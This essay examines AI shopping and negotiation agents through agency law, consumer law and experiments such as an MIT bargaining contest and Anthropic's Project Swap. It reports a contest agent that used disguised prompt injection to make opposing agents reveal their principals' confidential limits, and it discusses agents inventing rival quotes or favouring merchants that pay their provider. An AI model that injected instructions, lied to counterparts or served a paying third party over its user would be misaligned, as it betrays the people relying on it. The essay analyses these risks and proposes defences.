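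But Amazon also has a large advertising business to protect. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts its expected ad sales for 2026 at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay for a higher place in search results. Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, says Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denies that outside agents have hurt its advertising so far.

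Amazon CEO Andy Jassy has not ruled out working with outside agents. In October 2025 he said that Amazon would "find ways to partner" with them, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025). Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* reports that in April 2026 Amazon joined the council that guides Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. A year after his first remark, Jassy still expected to work with outside agents but wanted Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent on Amazon, according to iProUP's *CEO de Amazon desestima los agentes de compras con IA* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that he would work with them only if the parties agree on suitable commercial arrangements.

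Such a deal would not harm users if Amazon asked only that Muse identify itself and log in securely. But it could harm them if Meta promised to show Amazon's sponsored products first, or if Meta received a share of Amazon's sales and so gained by sending people there. A provider that relied on one large shop for many of its users' purchases could also hesitate to recommend that shop's rivals, for fear of losing access.

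Refusing a deal also has a cost. If Amazon sells the headphones for $110 and the best price elsewhere is $120, a perfectly loyal agent that cannot access Amazon costs its user $10. It should at least tell her that it did not check Amazon, so that she can look for herself.

### What the law expects of a human agent

A human who shops for someone else owes that person several duties. The American Law Institute sets them out in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow. A person becomes an agent by agreeing to act on someone else's behalf and under their control.

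The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a benefit from a third party in a deal made for the principal, or act for the other side, unless the principal consents. The duty of care requires the skill and diligence agents normally use in similar work. The duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions. The agent must also make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know. An agent that learned of a $75 lunch and mentioned only the $92 one would breach this duty to inform, even if it had no reason to favour the more expensive caterer.

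*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* applies the duty of loyalty to an AI agent whose company has a deal, perhaps for a commission, with the more expensive of two sellers. Staying within the buyer's budget would not be a defence for a human agent in that position. The buyer could usually claim the hidden commission without proving a loss.

The law places special limits on an agent who acts for both sides. In the lunch example, such an agent would know both sides' reservation prices. The office manager and the caterer can agree to this arrangement, but under the *Restatement* the agent must deal fairly with each, tell each that it represents the other, and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their decision. Once informed, either side can limit the agent to passing on messages or hire another agent to bargain.

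Meta could end up acting for both buyer and seller if a shopper's Muse bought from a shop that used Muse for Small Business. The two agents would be separate programs, but Meta would run both and could see the limits each side had set. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* suggests that companies in this position may have to stop information from passing between their services, as law firms do when they act for clients with competing interests.

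### Why the software is not a legal agent

These duties apply to persons, including companies. According to the *Restatement*'s official comments, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent. The Ninth Circuit likewise described the Assistant as a tool, although the judges were interpreting a hacking law.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew the terms. An "electronic agent", in the act's terms, is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, courts also can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In both statutes, "agent" is only a name for a tool, which has no legal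 duties to its user.

The Uniform Act lets a person escape a contract after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The rule would help a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 into a shop's chatbot, but probably not one whose own agent ordered 100, because she made no mistake herself in dealing with the shop.

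The provider, unlike its software, could be a legal agent. A company that offers to shop for people, and does so on its own servers, looks rather like a broker. The company could state in its terms that it is not an agent, but under the *Restatement* the parties' label does not settle the question. The user's control over the work and the provider's agreement to act for her matter more.

Perplexity's victory may make this harder to argue, because the company won by persuading the judges that the user acts on Amazon through a tool. A provider sued by its own user could likewise claim to have supplied only the tool. The judges left that question open, and the answer may depend on how much the provider decides for itself, since choosing which three stores to check is closer to a broker's work than filling in an address is.

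Users cannot count on English courts to infer a duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commissions from the lenders, owed those customers no fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that trustees and agents owe. The dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won compensation under consumer credit law because the hidden commission made up more than half of the total charge for his loan. A provider that openly earns its money from merchants' fees resembles those dealers more closely than one that advertises an agent working for the user.

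### A fiduciary duty for providers

A statute could settle the matter by imposing the duty on providers. Genasci Smith and colleagues, among others, have made the general case for this, and agency law adds a practical reason. A user with a disloyal agent would struggle to prove her loss, because she would have to discover the $120 headphones that it passed over. The provider's $3.90 fee would be easier to prove because it appears in the provider's accounts. If she could claim the fee, a provider would gain nothing by hiding it, and a court would not have to work out which headphones a loyal agent would have bought.

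One objection to banning such fees is the cost to users. At a 3 percent fee, Meta would earn $6 on a typical $200 purchase through Muse, or $18 from a person who made three a month. That is close to the $20 price of the cheaper paid plan. Without the fees, Meta might charge users about that much, and those who could not afford it would lose a free agent that usually serves them well. Britain accepted a similar cost when it stopped financial advisers from taking commissions on new retail investments at the end of 2012, and clients now pay for the advice directly. A milder rule could allow only fees that are the same for every shop.

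Critics also find the duty vague. It is hard to say whether an agent acted in a user's best interests when it chose sturdy shoes over stylish ones. The duty is much easier to apply if it covers only payments from sellers, because a tester can change who pays and see whether the recommendation changes. If an agent stops searching after three stores and no payment is involved, the question is instead whether it took enough care, and a court could compare it with other agents on the market.

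Consent may be the weakest point in the law's protection of buyers. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can consent in advance to a type of transaction, as long as the agent discloses the facts that matter. A provider could therefore add a line to its standard terms saying that merchants may pay it, and argue that every user had agreed. Aguirre and colleagues expected providers to bury disclosures this way. A stricter law could require consent at the moment of purchase, with a message such as "This shop pays us $3.90, and another sells the same headphones for $120." A provider that had to send that message would probably choose the cheaper shop. But the rule would do little for users who let their agents buy without asking, so lawmakers might have to protect them by banning the payment or banning agents from letting it influence their choices.

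### Consumer law on hidden payments

Consumer law already covers some hidden payments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the Commission's endorsement guides call for disclosure of a payment that people would not expect and that could change how much they trust a recommendation. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* recommends that policymakers extend such disclosure rules to AI answers and make clear that hidden commercial influence can be deceptive. Bartholomew and Becher mention US bills that would make companies reveal how they trained their models, but that information would not show who pays commissions.

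The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A higher commission counts as such a payment if it leads specifically to a higher ranking, but a general listing fee does not. A provider that moved shops up the list for paying a 5 percent commission instead of 3 percent would have to say so. If every shop paid 3 percent, the ban would not apply, although hiding the fee might still count as misleading consumers under the directive's general rules.

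The ban is written for a consumer who searches and sees results. An agent may search by itself and report only the purchase, so it is unclear whether its user ever receives "search results" that could be labelled. The general rule against leaving out important information is easier to apply, because it does not depend on the user seeing a list of results.

The United Kingdom has a similar general rule in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce the rule without going to court first, and it can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The EU and UK rules protect people who buy for themselves, so an office manager ordering lunch for her firm would have to rely on contract law and whatever the provider had promised.

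### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Loyal agents can also buy the wrong thing. In a Visa study of 22 AI models, reported by NDTV Profit, shopping agents failed in about 43 percent of test runs. In more than half of those failures, or over a fifth of all runs, the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements.

Suppose an agent buys a $40 ink cartridge that does not fit its user's printer. NDTV Profit reports that Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their digital agents do. It also reports that American Express protects cardholders against eligible charges that result from an agent's error, and that Stripe protects certain purchases made through its Link wallet, which Muse uses. Best Buy can treat the order as the customer's own, and she can still ask American Express or Stripe for the $40. If she used a card without such protection, she would depend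 on the shop's returns policy.

US credit card law may not help her either. It caps a cardholder's liability at $50 when someone without authority uses the card. But a buyer who gave her agent the card and asked it to buy ink has probably authorised the charge, even though the agent chose badly.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a consumer can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, though she might have to pay the postage. She can therefore undo many of her agent's mistakes at little or no expense. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or catering booked for a particular date, so a parent whose agent ordered the wrong birthday lunch could not rely on it. The United States has no general right to return online purchases.

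None of these arrangements, as NDTV Profit describes them, makes the agent's provider pay. Yet the provider can do most to prevent the mistake, for instance by having the agent check the printer model before ordering. If American Express or Stripe could recover its payments from the provider, the company best able to reduce errors would pay for them. A user who paid $10 too much for the right headphones would probably still get nothing back, because protection against errors is unlikely to cover a purchase that matches her request.

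## How hard the agent should bargain and when it must ask its principal

A buyer agent whose provider earns nothing from sellers still has to decide how hard to press them. If it owes the office manager the single-minded loyalty Kolt describes, it should look for the lowest price the caterer will accept. An honesty limit would forbid it from inventing a rival quote to get the lunch for $65. A fairness limit might also stop it from accepting a $65 price it had obtained honestly, because the caterer would earn almost nothing.

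Bargaining solely for the principal is easiest to defend when both sides are businesses. The caterer has its own agent to look after its profit. The office manager's agent doesn't know what the lunch costs to make, so it can hardly judge whether $65 is unfair. If it concedes $10 out of consideration for the caterer, it gives away the office manager's money without asking her.

Honesty toward the caterer also serves the buyer's own interests. If buyer agents often invented rival quotes, sellers would learn to ignore all such quotes, and her agent could no longer use a genuine $75 quote to bring a price down. Fairness matters more when the two sides must go on dealing with each other, as a tenant and a landlord do, or when the other side is a person with a weaker agent. But agents that are considerate to each other can hurt outsiders. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that companies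 told France's competition authority they feared collusion if agents negotiated prices among themselves.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish summary of the report, the company is weighing how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One source close to the company said Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow.

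### Keeping a limit secret, bluffing and lying

Suppose the office manager would pay up to $100 and no other caterer has replied yet. Her agent keeps her limit secret if it declines to discuss her budget. It bluffs if it pretends she is less willing to pay than she is, which experienced negotiators expect and discount. It lies if it says something false that it wants the caterer to believe, such as that a rival has quoted $65.

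The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the official comment, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. The comment also says that, by convention, negotiators do not ordinarily take price estimates, or a party's statements about what settlement it would accept, as statements of material fact. In a 2006 opinion, the association said that an employer's lawyer would break the rule by telling a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20.

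Anthropic's published constitution for Claude is stricter. It tells the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. The model can therefore advocate for its principal within the limits of honesty and, at most, a weak requirement of fairness. OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes the Acme example, concentrates on honesty towards the user. Both companies tell their models to treat commands in another party's messages as information, with no authority of their own.

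Here is how the lawyers' rule and Anthropic's constitution would probably apply to the lunch:

| What the agent tells the caterer | Model Rule 4.1 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss the budget" | Allowed | Allowed, if she has told it not to |
| "I can offer $70" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "She won't pay more than $80" | Usually allowed | Probably forbidden |
| "Another caterer has quoted $65" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

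Someone could defend the $80 bluff even under the constitution, which does not count role-play or persuasive writing as lying because they are not sincere assertions. The lawyers' exception rests on similar reasoning, since both sides know the convention. But another company's AI agent, or a person selling a sofa, may not know it. Anthropic reports that Rowan, the bicycle buyer in Project Deal, asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". A human seller would recognise the act. But if the agent had told the same hard-luck story in a plain voice, a seller might have believed it and lowered the price.

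An honest agent can reveal information by refusing to answer. Suppose the caterer's agent asks, "Could she go to $90?" If the buyer agent says no whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, declining reveals that she could, so the agent has to decline in both cases.

The office manager can also make a firm statement true by authorising the agent to spend only $80 for now. The agent can then honestly tell the caterer that it can't go higher without asking her. The economist Thomas Schelling described this use of limited authority in 1960. But if the caterer holds out for $85, the agent has to go back to her, and she has to answer before Friday's slot is gone.

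It is unclear how much a buyer loses by requiring its agent to be honest. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment on grocery bargaining, misleading claims gained the sellers little, but this doesn't show what would happen if one side lied about a rival offer the other couldn't check.

### What warmth and dominance gained

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested bargaining styles in a contest at MIT. People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over a chair's price, a lease, and the terms of a job. An early version of the paper covered 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

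Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions. Participants first tested their agents on the sale of a used lamp. The agents competed on the value they won for themselves, the total value of their deals to both sides, the impression they left on the other agent, and how few turns they needed.

In the chair negotiation, one side can gain a dollar only if the other loses one. The lease and job negotiations involve several issues, so both sides can gain by trading concessions. A tenant who does not mind when she moves in can accept the landlord's date in return for a lower rent.

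The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitive tactics. They checked some of the warmth and dominance scores against one researcher's own ratings. Then they fitted this equation to the results:

outcome = constant + *a* × warmth + *b* × dominance + chance

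Warm agents reached deals more often in every kind of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also won more points and created more value overall. Among completed deals, however, warm agents won fewer points than cold ones, so their advantage came from avoiding breakdowns. Dominant agents won more points in the deals they completed, but the two sides together gained less.

These results are less encouraging for someone buying a chair than the contest's publicity suggests. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) says that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold ones, but in the early version, warm agents won more for themselves in negotiations over several issues. When only the price was negotiated, warmth brought more deals and left a better impression on the other side. A buyer who will never meet the seller again may not care about the impression.

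The participants chose their own instructions, so the study also can't show that warmth caused the difference. People who told their agents to be warm may have written better instructions in other ways. An experiment could settle this by adding the same sentence, either warm or cold, to the instructions of a random half of the agents.

One participant told an agent called The Art of the Deal to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win value even for itself. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well on nearly every measure. Because it was as self-interested as The Art of the Deal, its success is weak evidence that fairness helps, but it does show that a warm manner can help an agent that bargains only for its own side.

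Before negotiating, the overall winner worked through its goals, how much each issue mattered, when it would walk away and what the other side's priorities were likely to be. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations. It beat 93 percent of the agents on value won for itself and ranked even higher on joint value and on the impression it left.

### When a breakdown is affordable

Whether hard bargaining pays depends partly on what the buyer can do if the talks fail:

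expected gain = chance of a deal × gain from the deal + chance of a breakdown × gain from the next-best option

Suppose a warm agent has a 90 percent chance of getting the office manager's lunch for $80, and a hard one has a 60 percent chance of getting it for $72. She would pay up to $100. Her only other option, if there is one, is a caterer who charges a fixed $85:

| Agent's style | Gain from a deal | Expected gain with no other caterer | Expected gain with the $85 caterer |
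|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | $20 | $18.00 | $19.50 |
| Hard | $28 | $16.80 | $22.80 |

(The figures are for illustration and do not come from the contest.)

The hard agent is the better choice for the office manager only if she has another reasonable way to get lunch, so an agent needs to know her alternatives before it chooses a style. The seller's alternatives matter too. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, MIT researcher Jared Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. That is a reason to set a fairness limit when a strong agent deals with someone who has no good alternative to a deal.

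### Getting the other agent to reveal its limit

One of the agents that won the most value for itself in the contest used prompt injection. Its messages contained disguised instructions that led opposing agents to reveal the offers they planned to make, including their final ones. It then pushed back whenever an opponent proposed terms less favourable to it than those the opponent had revealed. The researchers report that its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

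This goes beyond a bluff, because the agent tricks the opposing agent into revealing what its principal told it in confidence. The tactic also hurt the agent in the contest, where it ranked in the bottom 4 percent for the impression it left and did not win overall once that impression was counted. An ordinary seller faces no such penalty unless a marketplace rates its conduct or bans it.

Newer models may resist attacks better than GPT-4o mini did, as they did in the shopping tests with planted commands. A buyer can also protect herself without relying on the model, because an agent cannot reveal a number it does not have. If her provider tells the bargaining agent only that it may spend $80 for now, and stores the $100 figure in a separate program, even a successful attack reveals only the $80. The same limit also helped the agent bargain honestly. As a different precaution, the contest's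 overall winner included technical safeguards meant to keep opponents from reading its preparations.

### Ruthless and cooperative book traders

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, compared a harder bargaining style with a more considerate one, this time on behalf of real people. Across six offices, 201 employees each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then went onto a trading floor to find each of them a better book. Anthropic later re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions.

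Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half, the cooperative agents, were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book they liked. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on the cheaper Haiku. According to Clubic, cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones.

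Ruthless agents did only slightly better on average, but a small average difference can include larger losses for a few people. If most cooperative agents did as well as ruthless ones, the difference must have come from the employees whose agents gave up a better book. Those employees had not chosen to be generous, because Anthropic wrote their agents' instructions.

The experiment also left agents little room to bargain ruthlessly, because they swapped one book for another and could not press a seller for an extra $10. In Project Deal, agents could negotiate over price, and aggressive sellers did get higher prices, but according to The Decoder, only because they started with higher asking prices.

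Instructions mattered much less here than at MIT, where they separated the best agents from the worst. This may be because the MIT contestants competed to write detailed strategies for a single model, while Anthropic varied both its agents' attitude and the model. Changing an agent's attitude is also a much smaller intervention than giving it a full plan for preparing and trading concessions.

### Did the agents know what their people wanted?

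Clubic reports that the 0–1 score comes from Claude's ranking of the books for each person. An agent therefore scored well if it obtained a book that Claude expected its principal to like. This weakness matters more than the size of the score, because if Claude had misjudged a principal's tastes, her agent could trade skilfully and earn a high score for a book she did not want.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement directly by comparing the agent's ranking of 10 books with each participant's own. The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about two pairs in five wrong.

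Because Claude's ranking agreed with the person's on only 61 percent of pairs, the other results are worth less to the people involved. That level of agreement corresponds to a correlation of roughly one-third. If the score follows a book's position in Claude's ranking, and the two rankings agreed about as well on the traded books, a gain of 0.12 by Claude's ranking would be only about 0.04 by the person's own. The 0.02 gain from ruthlessness would shrink to less than 0.01.

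Anthropic reached the compatible conclusion that its agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants they represented. An office manager might gain more from an agent that knew her colleagues disliked last month's sandwiches than from one that bargained the price down another $3.

Preference elicitation is the economists' term for finding out what someone wants. Shahidi and Rusak expect AI agents to make it easier, and expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh better decisions against saving effort. An agent choosing books, for example, could learn a user's tastes in a five-minute chat. Asking the user to rank every book would be more accurate but would defeat the purpose of the agent.

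An agent can make better use of its principal's time by asking only about differences that affect the decision. It doesn't need to ask the office manager about dessert before any caterer offers it. If the two best quotes are $75 without dessert and $82 with it, the agent can ask whether dessert is worth the extra $7, and the answer decides between them. Before accepting a swap in the book market, an agent could ask its principal which of the two books she would rather read. She would have to answer a message, but the agent would then be nearly certain of her preference, instead of guessing it correctly three times in five.

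### Certifying an agent

According to Realtid, *Project Swap* compares AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. It suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they understand the particular client.

A general exam could measure many of the failures in earlier experiments by giving each agent the same purchases and checking whether it stayed within budget, compared all the quotes, kept a limit secret and avoided inventing rival offers. The exam could protect people who can afford only a basic agent. Clubic reports Vaccaro's warning that powerful agents could widen inequalities in bargaining power if the wealthy get them first. A minimum standard would not close that gap, but it would stop providers from selling agents that routinely fail their users.

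Testing whether an agent understands a particular person is harder. The provider could compare the agent's predictions with her actual choices, but ten books are too few. An agent that ranked ten books at random would agree with her on at least 28 of the 45 pairs about one time in five, so a result near Anthropic's average is weak evidence that one person's agent understands her, even though the average over many people is clearly better than chance. A dependable test would need many more choices, which the provider could collect from her ordinary purchases, though it would then learn more about her.

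### What a signed mandate proves

Under articles 1984 and following of the French Civil Code, a mandate gives a person the power to act in the principal's name, but only within the mandate's limits. An AI agent cannot legally hold a mandate because it is not a person, but software can produce a record with a similar purpose.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital mandates. When the user will not be present for the purchase, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that states what the agent may buy and any conditions, such as a price limit or deadline. When she is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price after the merchant has confirmed them. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

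A digital signature is made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text was signed with that secret key and hasn't been altered since. Suppose the office manager signs the mandate "lunch for eight on Friday, no nuts, up to $100", and her agent buys a $92 lunch. The caterer can produce the mandate if she later says she never asked for lunch, and she can produce it if the caterer charges $110.

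The signature cannot prove that she was the person holding the phone or that she understood what she signed, and it doesn't settle what her words meant. If the lunch includes pesto with pine nuts, which cooks often treat as nuts and botanists class as seeds, both sides can cite the sentence she signed to support their reading. A cart mandate would list the pesto, but she would still have to notice it.

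A mandate also doesn't show that the agent served her well. The $92 lunch is within the limit even if the agent ignored a $75 quote, lied to the caterer or chose the caterer that pays the agent's provider. Checking for this requires a record of the search, the messages and the payments between companies. The signed assignment that Anthropic has reportedly considered could include rules of conduct, such as a ban on inventing rival quotes, but her signature would prove only that she agreed to them.

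Mandates also protect the companies against the user. A bank that holds her signed limit of $100 has a stronger argument that she authorised a bad $92 purchase than if she had only typed a request. That is reasonable when she gave a clear instruction, but less so when the agent's provider drafted a broad mandate and she signed it just to dismiss the screen. A provider could reduce the problem by limiting each mandate to one purchase with a short deadline and letting her cancel it at any time before the sale.

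### When approval helps

Under the American Bar Association's rules, the client decides whether to settle a civil case. The lawyer must promptly pass on a settlement offer unless the client has already said what would be acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to decide. A buyer agent could work the same way. For example, the office manager could let it accept any nut-free lunch under $75 and require it to ask about any other offer.

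How much the principal should delegate depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. In the Visa study that NDTV Profit reported, about 43 percent of runs failed, and over a fifth of all runs ended with the wrong product. If the other failures ended without a purchase, more than a quarter of purchases were of the wrong product.

Visa has an interest in the subject because it earns money from card payments, including those that agents make, and promotes its own system for identifying trustworthy agents. A high failure rate helps Visa argue for such controls, although a rate high enough to put shoppers off agents would hurt it. The 43 percent figure is also an average across many models and depends on the tasks Visa chose, so someone using one agent for a simple order could face a much lower risk.

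Still, at anything like that error rate, a request for approval is worth reading. Its value is:

gain from asking = chance the purchase is wrong × chance she notices × loss avoided − cost of the interruption

Suppose a wrong purchase costs the user $15 in postage and trouble, and answering a request costs her 50 cents' worth of attention:

| Chance the purchase is wrong | Chance she notices | Gain from asking |
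|---|---|---|
| 27% | 80% | $2.74 |
| 27% | 10% | −$0.10 |
| 1% | 80% | −$0.38 |

(The 27 percent follows from the Visa figures, and the other numbers are for illustration.)

The middle row describes routine clicking, where the user approves purchases without reading the request. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, so the request wastes her time. Her approval may also leave her worse off than the table shows, because the provider can cite it if she complains.

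The last row shows how better agents make this more likely. When 99 purchases in 100 are right, a person has little reason to read each request carefully, and she may miss the one that is wrong. If she has an 80 percent chance of noticing a mistake, asking at that error rate is worthwhile only when the mistake would cost more than $62.50. As its agent improves, a provider should therefore have it ask less often about small purchases but keep asking about those that are expensive or hard to undo.

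### The cost of waiting for people

Evidence on how much attention agents demand comes from offices. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

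Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users, and few people run enough shopping agents to fill half a week. The 80 percent figure also measures only what causes delays, not how much harm they do. Waiting an hour for an answer about headphones probably does no harm, while waiting an hour for an answer about the last plumber available today may lose the booking. Still, people who delegate their groceries, bills and travel to separate agents could face a small version of the same problem.

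An agent can ask its principal fewer questions without making more of the decisions itself. The office manager's agent could collect all the quotes and send her one message at noon, showing the $92 lunch beside the $75 one and explaining what the extra $17 buys. She would then choose between them herself. If the message showed a single offer with a button to approve it, she would only be asked to confirm a choice the agent had already made.

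Fixed limits can handle some of the remaining cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent committed the user to $900. If it had first asked for approval by announcing "$100 off", the user might have carelessly agreed. A payment program that enforced the $500 limit would have stopped the purchase, and the agent would have had to ask openly for another $400.

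Other requests depend on what happens during the negotiation. An agent should ask when the seller proposes something the mandate does not cover, wants personal information unrelated to the order, or says something that might change the principal's mind. If the caterer mentions that its kitchen also handles peanuts, the agent needs to tell the office manager, even though the price is within her limit and a rule based only on price would allow the purchase.

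A provider can check whether its approval requests still work by recording how often users change or reject what the agent proposes, and how often they return something they approved. When users approve nearly everything, the provider is probably asking too often if they return little, but if they return a lot, they have stopped reading the requests, and more of the same kind will not help them.
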